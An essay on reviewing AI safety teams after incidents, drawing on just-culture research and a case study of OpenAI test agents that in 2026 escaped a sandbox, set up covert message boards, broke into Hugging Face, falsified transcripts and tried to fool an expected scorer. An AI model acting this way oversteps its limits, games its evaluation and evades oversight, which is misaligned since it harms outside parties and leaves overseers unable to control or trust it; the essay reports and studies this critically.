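# Reviewing AI developers' safety teams after incidents without discouraging reporting or escalation

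## What a review after a safety failure must decide

A post-incident review examines how a failure happened and what should be done about it. Hospitals, airlines and railways have run such reviews for decades. AI developers now run them too, because an AI system can break into a computer it had no permission to access, or get round a limit its operator had set, and someone then has to explain why nobody stopped it. The explanation usually involves the developer's safety team, the staff who test, monitor and contain its models and who can advise against a training run or a release.

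Reviewing a safety team after an incident is awkward because the developer depends on that team for the next warning. Staff may start warning about everything if managers use the review to punish missed warnings, or stop warning at all if managers use it against people who spoke up.

Suppose an engineer on a safety team sees in a log on Monday that a model under test tried to reach an outside server and that the firewall blocked it. This is a *near miss*, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. She takes it for a routine software update and tells no one. On Wednesday the model gets past the firewall, and the company has an *incident*, an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. Telling the head of the team on Monday would have been an *escalation*, which means passing a concern to someone with more authority to act on it.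 Because nobody escalated a real problem, this was a *miss*. If she had escalated and the traffic really had been a software update, she would have raised a *false alarm*. Now suppose the company dismisses her, and a colleague responds by forwarding every blocked connection, whether or not he thinks it matters. These are *defensive warnings*, which he gives mainly to protect himself from later blame.

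### Who comes under review, and by whom

The engineer was the person closest to the failure, but others may have contributed to it. Managers decided how many people watch the logs and how much weight a warning carries against a launch date. Outside evaluators, the firms and non-profits that test models for developers, may have set up the test. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute examine some models before release and may have examined this one. A review confined to the safety team will find only that team's errors. If the engineer had escalated on Monday and a manager had held her message until after the launch, the same events on Wednesday would call for a very different report.

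A review may try to answer four questions: what happened, why it happened, who should be held accountable, and what must change. Logs can supply most of the timeline, but reviewers need an engineer's candid account to learn why she mistook a log entry for a software update. Deciding who should be held accountable requires a standard of conduct and a fair chance for the accused to reply. A list of changes is of little use unless someone with power over budgets and release dates has agreed to it.

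Companies, governments and courts use several kinds of inquiry. In an internal review, the company's own staff examine the failure. They are quick and know the systems, but they may be judging their friends or their boss. In a commissioned outside review, the company hires outsiders and usually decides what they may examine and whether anyone else sees the findings. In an independent investigation, the investigating body chooses its own scope and the company cannot dismiss it. A disciplinary or legal inquiry, run by an employer, regulator or prosecutor, determines whether someone broke a duty and what penalty follows. One event can lead to several inquiries. For example, OpenAI and outside researchers each examined the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

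Doing everything in one process is a problem because the person who knows most about a failure often has the most to lose by describing it. *Just culture* (Dekker, 2008) describes what happened after a pipeline exploded near Bellingham, Washington, in 1999 and killed three people. While the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, was studying the causes, federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation and reportedly pressed the pipeline operator's employees to talk. Several employees invoked their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves and refused to answer questions from the Safety Board as well as the police.

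In New Zealand, the threat of prosecution also changed the behavior of pilots who were not under suspicion. Accident investigators gave prosecutors the cockpit voice recorder from a 1995 airliner crash that killed four people. The pilots survived and faced manslaughter charges. Other pilots sued to keep such recordings from the police and lost. They soon began disabling the recorders on their own flights, and the country had to change its law. Dekker also cites a 50% fall in incident reports after prosecutors in the Netherlands took air traffic controllers to court over a near miss. The Dutch case is less convincing than Bellingham and New Zealand, where people visibly withdrew evidence in response to the threat. The Dutch figure comes second-hand from an article in a controllers' magazine, and a before-and-after change in one country could have other causes.

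A milder penalty can have the same effect. In *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, a primer for hospital executives, David Marx (2001) describes a new employee who draws blood from a patient early in the morning. The rules require her to label the tubes at the bedside, but the bright light annoys the patient, so she turns it off and labels them at the nurses' station. There she mistakes an unlabelled tube from someone else, which a nurse has just put down, for one of hers. The patient later has a moderately severe reaction to the wrong blood. Marx asks whether the employee would have told this story if she had known that she would be disciplined for knowingly breaking procedure. She might have reported that she followed the procedure and had no idea how the mix-up occurred, and the hospital would not have learned that a patient's annoyance at the light led her to label the tubes at the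 nurses' station.

The common remedy is to keep the inquiries separate. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, James Reason (1997) wrote that whoever collects and analyses reports should have no power to discipline. This was one of five conditions for getting people to report that he named after looking at two successful aviation reporting schemes. The others were protection from discipline as far as practicable, confidentiality, quick and useful feedback, and an easy form. Aviation authorities also have rules against punishing people based on certain reports. But the separation is incomplete. Dekker points out that even where the law keeps an accident report out of court, a prosecutor can still read it once it is published. Stricter separation also keeps information from people with a good claim to it, such as patients and their families.

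### Just culture and its tests

Even when a company separates its inquiries, the disciplinary one needs a standard. Safety-critical industries usually use *just culture*, which spares honest error and punishes recklessness or deliberate harm. The psychologist James Reason argued for it against two simpler rules. He held that punishing every unsafe act would be unacceptable, since competent people make errors all the time. A blanket amnesty would lack credibility with the workforce, because people at the front line generally know who habitually bends the rules, and seeing them go unpunished undermines the disciplinary system.

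Marx, an engineer who became a lawyer, has done much to turn the idea into categories. In 2001 he used four overlapping labels: human error, negligence, recklessness and the knowing violation of a rule. By 2007, when the American government's patient safety site PSNet published the interview *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, he had settled on three classes. Honest error is inadvertent, like drifting above the speed limit without noticing. At-risk behaviour is a habitual short cut that the person has convinced himself is safe, such as skipping the second identity check on a patient he knows. Recklessness is choosing to endanger others, even without wanting to hurt them, and the standard example is drunk driving. Marx recommends coaching and better systems for at-risk behaviour, and punishment for recklessness. He adds that nurse managers name at-risk behaviour when asked which class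 contributes most to harm, though this is his account of their opinion and not a measurement.

On a safety team, mistyping an address in a firewall rule would be an honest error. Muting a noisy monitor overnight because everyone on the rota does it would be a risky habit. Signing a containment check in a colleague's name so that a training run can start would be reckless, however well the run went. Marx describes a similar forgery in a hospital, where a technologist who was not on speaking terms with her supervisor faked another colleague's initials on a blood check. The right blood went out and no patient was harmed, but Marx still treats this as the most culpable conduct in his three worked cases, ahead of the mislabelling of a tube that made a patient ill.

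Many employers discipline staff according to the result of an error. Parkland Hospital in Dallas used to score nurses' medication errors by points. An error that did no harm added 5 points, a death added 70, and a total above 55 left the nurse open to dismissal for gross negligence. Even a careful nurse could therefore be dismissed over a single death. Marx estimated that an intoxicated nurse who got lucky might score between 10 and 20. Psychologists have found the same tendency in experiments and call it *outcome bias*, which means judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what people knew when they made it.

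Marx objects to disciplining every knowing breach of a rule, though this looks fairer and is easier to administer, because knowing breaches are everywhere. One US airline found them in more than half of its maintenance mishaps, and most had become habits that the workforce did not realize raised the risk. If every breach is punished, employees will report that they followed procedure even when they did not. Some breaches are also right, as when a rule does not suit a particular patient. So Marx would ask whether the person knew of a serious, unjustifiable risk and took it anyway. Even on his account, it remains disputed whether to punish negligence, where someone should have seen the risk and did not. Supporters argue that the threat makes people take more care, while opponents argue that it cannot deter someone who does not know he is doing anything wrong.

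Reason put the inquiry into an order. His decision tree covers one unsafe act at a time, so a reviewer with a chain of errors has to go through it repeatedly:

1. Did the person intend the act, and intend its consequences? If both, this is sabotage or something close to it, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. Was the person under the influence of alcohol or drugs? A medical reason for taking them mitigates the blame without removing it.
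3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If so, was that procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct? Breaking a good procedure may be reckless. Breaking an unworkable one points to a fault in the system.
4. Would a comparable colleague have done the same? If not, did poor training, poor selection or inexperience explain the difference? Only if none of them did does negligence become a possibility.
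5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? This has no necessary bearing on guilt for the present error, but it may call for retraining or a different job.

Question 4 is the *substitution test*, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. The reviewer imagines someone with similar qualifications and experience in the person's place, and asks whether the substitute would have acted differently, given how events looked at the time. If the substitute probably would not have, blaming the person only hides a defect in the system. Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made the same sort of error.

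Someone who fails the test may still not be to blame. A technician whose faulty wiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London failed it, in Reason's judgement, because a properly trained colleague would have worked differently. But he was largely self-taught and nobody had supervised him adequately, and the official inquiry traced the underlying problem to the system. Reason guesses that at least 90% of unsafe acts are blameless, citing experience but no data.

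The substitution test compares a person with others in the same trade, so it cannot show whether the trade's usual practice is safe, which matters in a young field. If every safety team mutes its noisy monitors at night, every engineer who does so passes. That is arguably fair to the engineer, but it leaves the practice itself unexamined. Marx describes the same problem with hand-washing in hospitals. He says everybody would consider a surgeon reckless for refusing to scrub before an operation, yet doctors on their rounds follow the hand hygiene standard about half the time and keep their hospital privileges. In his view, a hospital can change what counts as reckless by declaring an omission reckless, but only if it then acts on the declaration, because staff will otherwise ignore it.

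### Someone still has to draw the line

Dekker's objection is more fundamental. He argues that proposals for a just culture treat culpability as part of the act itself, which careful enough questions will reveal. But each of Reason's questions requires a further judgement, such as what counts as intent, who proves it, and whose idea of a workable procedure applies. A 2003 European Union directive told states not to prosecute people who report incidents except in cases of gross negligence, but left those states' courts to decide what gross negligence was. For Dekker, who draws the line between acceptable and culpable acts matters more than where it is drawn. Official guidance has partly accepted this point. EATM's *Just Culture Guidance Material for Interfacing with the Judicial* (2022), written for European air traffic management, concedes that the line that defines a just culture also makes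 one hard to put into practice.

Recent evidence supports him on the middle of the scale. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed 449 people in Spain short films of incidents in hospitals, clinics and nursing homes. Of these, 318 were health professionals and 131 were patient representatives, journalists and others with a public voice. Working alone and in writing, the viewers classified each behaviour as honest error, at-risk behaviour or recklessness. Of 2,610 usable judgements, 48.4% matched the answer the researchers had set beforehand, compared with the third or so expected from guessing. Agreement was 67.4% for recklessness and 46.0% for at-risk behaviour.

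The researchers deliberately chose behaviours close to the boundaries, and their reference answers were their own consensus, which nobody outside the group had validated. Plainer cases would produce more agreement, but disciplinary panels rarely have to decide plain cases. Panels also work under a pressure that the researchers deliberately removed by showing no deaths in their films. Awkwardly for reformers, among groups who had watched the same films, the researchers found no reliable difference between professionals and the public in how often they matched the reference answers. Expertise in the work may still be valuable for other reasons.

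A company cannot avoid drawing the line, and Dekker does not really dispute this. Somebody will decide whether the engineer keeps her job, and without a stated standard the decision will depend on how much press coverage the incident gets. Dekker writes that such judgements are possible, and that a system without blame can still hold people to account by having them explain what they did and help to repair it. The philosophical gap is also narrower than it sounds. *Improving responses to safety incidents* observes that people who believe in sanctions for wrongdoers and people who believe in little or no blame both assume that only those who deserve a penalty should get one. Supporters of restorative justice would move further from punishment. *Restorative Just Culture* objects that culpability algorithms typically end in warnings and suspensions, and presents repair as more constructive.

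Most of Dekker's own remedies concern procedure. He wants a safety department outside the chain of command to handle the aftermath of an incident, so that the first person to deal with the practitioner involved is not necessarily her direct manager. He wants her peers to help decide her standing, and he wants staff to know in advance whom they must talk to and whom they need not talk to. Reason had already proposed that a "jury" of peers apply his substitution test, and he left the cases in the middle of his decision tree to careful judgement, so the two men agree more than their different terms suggest.

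None of the candidates is ideal for an AI developer. The manager who wanted the launch has an obvious interest in the answer. Peers are scarce, and most are either the engineer's colleagues or a competitor's employees. A government institute that tested the model has its own record to protect. Dekker warns of a similar conflict in aviation, where a regulator that can prosecute may gain by blaming a pilot for something its own oversight failed to catch. A mixed panel, with members and rules settled before any incident, seems the least bad arrangement. The panel's rules also have to be consistent with the company's ordinary personnel rules. ECRI's *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior* describes health-care leaders who can define these terms correctly while their human resources policies prescribe an unjust disciplinary process.

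### How blame changes the next warning

A disciplinary panel judges past conduct, but other staff use its verdict to predict how the company will treat them. Simple decision theory shows how they might respond.

Let p be the probability, as the engineer sees it, that an observation is a real problem. Let m be the cost to her of a miss and c the cost to her of a false alarm, counting everything she minds: blame, wasted time, lost standing, her own conscience. If she escalates, she pays c whenever the concern proves empty, so her expected cost is (1 − p)c. If she keeps quiet, she pays m whenever the problem is real, and her expected cost is pm. Escalating is cheaper when pm is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

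p > c/(c + m).

How likely a problem must be before a team member should speak up depends only on how bad it is to miss a real problem relative to raising a false alarm. If missing a real problem is nineteen times as bad, she should speak up about anything with more than a one-in-twenty chance of being real.

Doctors have long reasoned this way. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived probability thresholds for choosing between treating a patient, testing further and doing neither. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same fraction as above to alerts in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The consequences weighed there are operational, whereas m and c here fall on the person deciding, and a review can change them overnight without changing how dangerous the AI system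 is. In these terms, a defensive warning is one that meets the employee's threshold but would not meet the organisation's.

In this invented example, a safety team records 1,000 unusual observations. Fifty of them each have a 30% chance of being a real problem, 150 each have a 6% chance, and 800 each have a 2% chance. The expected numbers of real problems in the three groups are 15, 9 and 16, or 40 in total. The team has time to investigate 250 observations.

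| Situation | c | m | Threshold | Escalated | Investigated | Real problems found (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary costs | 1 | 19 | 5% | 200 | 200 | 24 |
| Heavy blame for misses | 1 | 99 | 1% | 1,000 | 250, at random | about 10 |
| Speaking up is costly | 10 | 19 | about 34% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When misses and false alarms carry ordinary consequences, staff pass on the 50 strongest observations and the 150 middling ones, and the team has time to investigate them all. It misses the 16 real problems among the 800 faint signals. After an incident, management blames staff more harshly for misses, and m rises to 99. Every observation now clears the threshold, so the team investigates a quarter of them at random and finds a quarter of the 40 real problems. The harsher blame has increased the number of missed problems from 16 to 30, although no individual can now be at fault, because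 everybody escalated everything. In the last row, false alarms have serious consequences for the people who raise them, and staff log but do not escalate even observations with a 30% chance of being a real problem.

Small changes can matter more than the table suggests. With c at 1, m could rise from 19 to almost 49 and staff would still escalate the same 200 observations; above 49, they would escalate all the rest too. But if c rose only from 1 to 1.25, with m still at 19, the threshold would pass 6% and staff would stop escalating the middle group, which includes nine real problems. Real observations do not fall into three distinct groups, so a real team's behavior would change more gradually than in this example.

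The model also assumes that all staff have the same amount to lose and know the true probabilities. Neither is true in practice, and the paper on security alerts allows for imperfect knowledge of the probabilities by adding a margin, escalating highly uncertain alerts even when they fall slightly below the threshold. The model allows only silence or escalation, although an engineer could also spend another hour examining the log. It also assumes that an investigation always recognises a real problem, and that escalating ends the employee's liability even if nobody reads what she sent.

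The model also assumes that the engineer is penalized for speaking up only when her warning is wrong, but some employers penalize correct warnings too. Suppose she faces an additional penalty s for any escalation, right or wrong, because her manager resents the delay. The threshold becomes (c + s)/(c + m). Once s is as large as m, the threshold reaches 100%, and she stays silent even when she is certain. A penalty for false alarms alone cannot do that, however large it is. If a company never blamed anyone for a miss and m really fell to zero, any penalty for a false alarm would be enough to silence everybody, though conscience presumably keeps m well above zero in most people.

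The harm from heavy blame in this example depends mainly on the assumption that investigators cannot sort the flood of reports. If they can, heavy blame does almost no harm. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which concerns when an automated decision should go to a human reviewer, states that a fixed review budget should go first to the cases with the largest expected saving. Here the team would investigate all 50 strong observations, all 150 middling ones and 50 of the faint ones, and would expect to find 25 real problems, one more than without heavy blame. Partial sorting recovers part of the loss. If investigators can pick out only the 50 strong observations, they find 15 real problems there and about 5 more from 200 random draws on the rest. The benefit of extra reviewing must also justify its expense. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop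 Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a break-even expense for human review, below which sending ambiguous cases to people lowers the total expected loss.

The staff who made the observations are the obvious people to sort them, but fear of blame distorts their estimates too. An engineer who marks an item "probably nothing" and turns out to be wrong has left a written record of her mistake. If the company punishes her for it, staff will mark every later item urgent, and investigators will again be picking items at random unless they can rank them from the logs themselves.

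## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: two investigations of one incident

The engineer who took a blocked connection for a software update is invented, but she had real counterparts at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Three times between late May and early July, OpenAI's staff noticed AI agents doing things that the company had meant to make impossible. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line.) In the second week of July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. On 26 August OpenAI published its account of the incident, and three outside researchers published another. Readers can learn a great deal from the two accounts about what the agents did and why, but much less about what the people did.

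### The attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. Nearly all the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

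According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble started earlier, in training. On 12 May an agent that could not find a file left a note asking for it on an internal service that supplies agents with software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board as well. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had closed off. A month later agents gained administrator control of the package service, and on 4 July their traffic overloaded it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the end of 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

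From 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production workers (the processes that handle users' datasets), gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's own systems led its investigators to files the agents had left. On 20 July they found Hugging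 Face credentials in those files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in.

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. It had discovered that its own agents were responsible a week after the attack ended, and it relied on Hugging Face's findings to confirm the link. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. His statement does not settle whether any law required OpenAI to report the incident.

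### What staff had seen by then

OpenAI writes that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. It discloses nothing more about this episode, including which team this was, how the team interpreted what it saw, or whether anyone passed the information on.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to be stopped. OpenAI does not say whom they advised, who made the decision, or what they considered. The agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, but the responders apparently did not discover this until the outage.

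When they discovered it on 5 July, they quickly took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day, and evaluations restarted on 7 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) adds that OpenAI "gave approval" for the restart, but neither account identifies who approved it or what that person knew.

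What that person knew matters because OpenAI has admitted that, during the clean-up of 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand why agents' communication mattered. Their own responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warning signs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), writing that on multiple occasions an OpenAI team saw the message board and decided not to interfere, halt work or tell anyone higher up. OpenAI's technical report doesn't establish this, though it may well be right. The report records that the team saw the board in late May, but it doesn't record a decision. OpenAI describes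 only the leaders in charge of incident response as unaware, so the team might have told a research manager who did nothing. In that case the failure would be the manager's, and a review that started from the team would blame the wrong people.

The advice of 27 June is easier to judge, though the risk of outcome bias is also greatest there. Reason's substitution test gives a mixed result. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a responder would expect traffic that looks like an attack. Nobody yet knew of harm outside the company. OpenAI also appears to have had no settled list of agent behaviours that required escalation, since it promised in August to develop one. But the responders had seen agents that were supposed to work alone communicate with one another and use a shared service to reach the rest of the network. Neither behaviour was part of the ExploitGym test. A comparable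 colleague might have let the run continue, but it is harder to defend leaving the head of incident response unaware of the board for a week.

It is unclear whether an earlier warning would have prevented the attack. Repairs in early July fixed the flaw that agents had used to gain administrator control and removed a login that many workloads shared, but agents then set up a new message board by a different method. If leaders had known about the first board, they might have watched for a second or kept the evaluations off for longer. They might also have judged that the repairs had solved the problem.

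OpenAI's report does not address accountability. It names no employee and does not say whether anyone was disciplined.

### The two investigations compared

OpenAI started both investigations. For the second, it let three researchers into its offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR.

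| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who worked on it | Company staff, outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike | Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher |
| Scope | Technical lessons, from the first signs in spring to the clean-up in late July | Seven agreed questions about the agents, from 26 June to 13 July |
| Access | Its own systems, logs and staff | About 1,300 agent transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, talks with nine researchers |
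| Time | About five weeks from discovery to publication | Six days on site, with drafting in between |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | OpenAI could redact non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms |
| Staff decisions | A few sentences | Outside the seven questions |
| Corrective steps | A plan for security, monitoring, training and incident response | Outside the scope |

The second inquiry is an outside review, not an independent investigation, under the distinction drawn earlier, whatever its title. OpenAI chose the dates it covered. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because agents first obtained administrator access to the package service that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came then. The start date excluded the team that saw the message board in late May. The alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July fell within the period, but none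 of the seven questions covered what staff had known or decided. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

Shortly before its agreement with OpenAI, METR described what a full independent investigation should cover, including whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. The agreement covered only the narrower inquiry. Six of the inquiry's questions came from METR's list, and OpenAI added one on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

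Even this limited job would have gone badly in the two days that OpenAI first allowed. On their first visit, Wijk and colleagues received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later sampled 100 random messages from the board, found 15 that concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. They warned OpenAI that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited them back with about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them. They also learned on this last visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

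OpenAI deserves credit for not publishing after two days, when it could already have claimed an outside review. But the review depended heavily on OpenAI's goodwill. The researchers could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

They also had far more material than three people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models involved in the attack. This used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. They found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but they say they could not have ruled it out.

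### What they found about the agents

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 joined the attack. Among the agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. The outside researchers found that many agents could already work out the correct answers. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly, so their aim was to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

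The difference affects which precautions would help. If agents were mainly looking for answers, keeping answer keys off the internet would remove much of the incentive. It would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers and were trying to deceive the examiner.

The transcripts also show that press accounts from July were too gentle on the agents. Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In many passages, however, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The researchers searched the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

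OpenAI had better evidence on why the agents behaved this way because it could examine their training. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Training had also rewarded similar conduct. In one task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied the answer and received a positive score. OpenAI reports that this sort of probing became more frequent during one of the research model's training runs.

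OpenAI nonetheless calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". An attack of this kind on another company was unexpected, but the behaviour behind it was less so. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

### The dispute over access

OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much the outsiders should see. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, said he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. It later dismissed him, for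 reasons the two sides dispute.

Glaese and Korbak both had a point. Agents' transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models, which would interest a competitor. But an outsider who sees only what the company selects can be misled without anyone intending it, as happened with the first 285 transcripts. Letting outsiders read freely on site but restricting what they may publish addresses much of both concerns, and OpenAI had moved some way towards this by the third visit.

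In return, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues had quoted more than 100 passages of agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, and they had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and they made changes in response. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is a useful safeguard because they could have withheld it if OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them say so.

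More troublingly, the researchers write in a footnote to the report that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. METR depends on good relations with AI companies. This concern affected judgement calls they made during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. So the reviewers faced much the same problem as a company reviewing its own safety team. They were honest to disclose the pressure, but readers can't tell from the disclosure which sentences would have been more critical without it.

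As is normal for its reviews, METR took no payment apart from the credits. Greenblatt could be suspected of bias against OpenAI, because he had publicly called for an investigation before he joined this one. METR has since hired him. Neither fact suggests that he favored OpenAI, and a company that wanted a lenient reviewer would probably have chosen someone else. A stronger reason for caution is that Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Their work therefore does not confirm what OpenAI says about its staff.

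### Culture or basic controls

David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, argues in an essay that a culture of trial and error is at fault. Some of OpenAI's own account fits this. Two days after responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, OpenAI was running the evaluations again with the known holes patched. OpenAI also writes that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, which are tricks that earn a model a good score without doing the task as intended. Fixing problems after they appear works well enough if each failure stays inside the laboratory and the company learns from it. In July the failure affected someone outside OpenAI, and the lessons of May and June had not spread widely enough to help.

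An explanation that blames culture is easy to agree with but hard to test. Trying things and fixing what breaks is also how anyone learns what a new model can do, and OpenAI ran ExploitGym to learn about a danger before customers encountered it. The outside researchers note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, so OpenAI's habits cannot be the whole explanation. A narrower claim would be more useful. On 7 July somebody decided that OpenAI understood the previous failure well enough to restart, and a reviewer could ask what evidence that person had and whether anyone had to approve the decision.

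Another criticism is that basic security controls would have been enough, and some of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI. Many research workloads shared one set of credentials for the package service, and those were all that agents needed to build the first message board. At least one weakness that agents exploited on 19 July, when they took over part of OpenAI's infrastructure, was already public. OpenAI writes that fundamentals such as strong authentication, and giving each user only the access it needs, remain as vital as ever.

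OpenAI removed the shared credentials on 5 and 6 July, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July, partly through previously unknown flaws. Better routine security would have slowed the agents and might have exposed them sooner, but it probably would not have stopped them. Isolating the test environment completely would have been far more likely to work. OpenAI did this after 20 July, initially by blocking all outbound traffic from these workloads and then by removing the package service from the environment. The measure is simple in principle, but it deprives researchers of tools that some of their experiments need. OpenAI says its earlier rules balanced security against usefulness.

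If the criticism is even partly right, the people on call bear less responsibility, because they did not choose the shared credentials or decide how much network access a hacking test should have. Other people made those decisions long before the alert of 27 June, and a review that starts with the alert will miss them.

### What OpenAI changed for the next responder

Besides tighter isolation, OpenAI promised changes to how staff respond to warnings. It is writing down which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part in a response, and who may pause a run or approve a restart. It is also building tools to halt evaluations across the company. Automated monitors now read agents' reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and page them at any hour for the most severe cases. In September, OpenAI added a disclosure procedure.

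OpenAI's most interesting change is to make pausing the default. It now expects staff who receive a page to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the default was apparently to let the run continue unless the staff on call had a reason to stop it. In the earlier threshold model, the change should reduce what staff personally stand to lose from a false alarm, because someone who pauses a harmless run has only followed instructions and no longer has to set her own judgement against a colleague's deadline.

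The rule could also go wrong if the monitors often raise false alarms, and OpenAI has not published how often they do. With many false alarms a night, researchers would lose a lot of work to pauses, and the people on call would come under pressure to declare alerts false before the half-hour is up. They would then be signing a definite statement that the alert was harmless, which is worse to have on file after an incident than an opinion that a run need not stop. For the rule to last, a company would have to promise some protection to staff who follow it in good faith and get it wrong, and OpenAI's plan does not promise any.

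OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Wijk and colleagues did not examine this estimate, and it is for a system that OpenAI expanded after learning what the attack looked like. An alert also reached staff on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, so the rule about what to do with an alert may matter more than the extra alerts.

### Whether the silence protects candour

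Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's report quotes essentially no reasoning from its models and none from its employees. Wijk and colleagues quote the models' reasoning, but neither report quotes the employees'. The public can therefore read what an agent wrote to itself before attacking Hugging Face, but not why a responder thought the run of 27 June could continue.

OpenAI would presumably answer that it never set out to explain this. It limits the report to technical lessons and states that it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI has decent reasons not to be more specific in public. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, and if their accounts could reach a prosecutor, staff might stop talking, as the pipeline employees at Bellingham did. They might also be less frank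 if they expected their words to be published.

These are reasons to leave out names, but weaker reasons to leave out decisions. Without publicly identifying anyone, OpenAI could have written, for example, that the team in May thought the message board was a harmless curiosity, or that the team told a manager who was busy with a launch. It could also have said whether the staff on call had the authority to stop the run themselves, and whether the person who approved the restart had heard of the message board. Colleagues would recognise the people concerned, but they already know who was on call that night.

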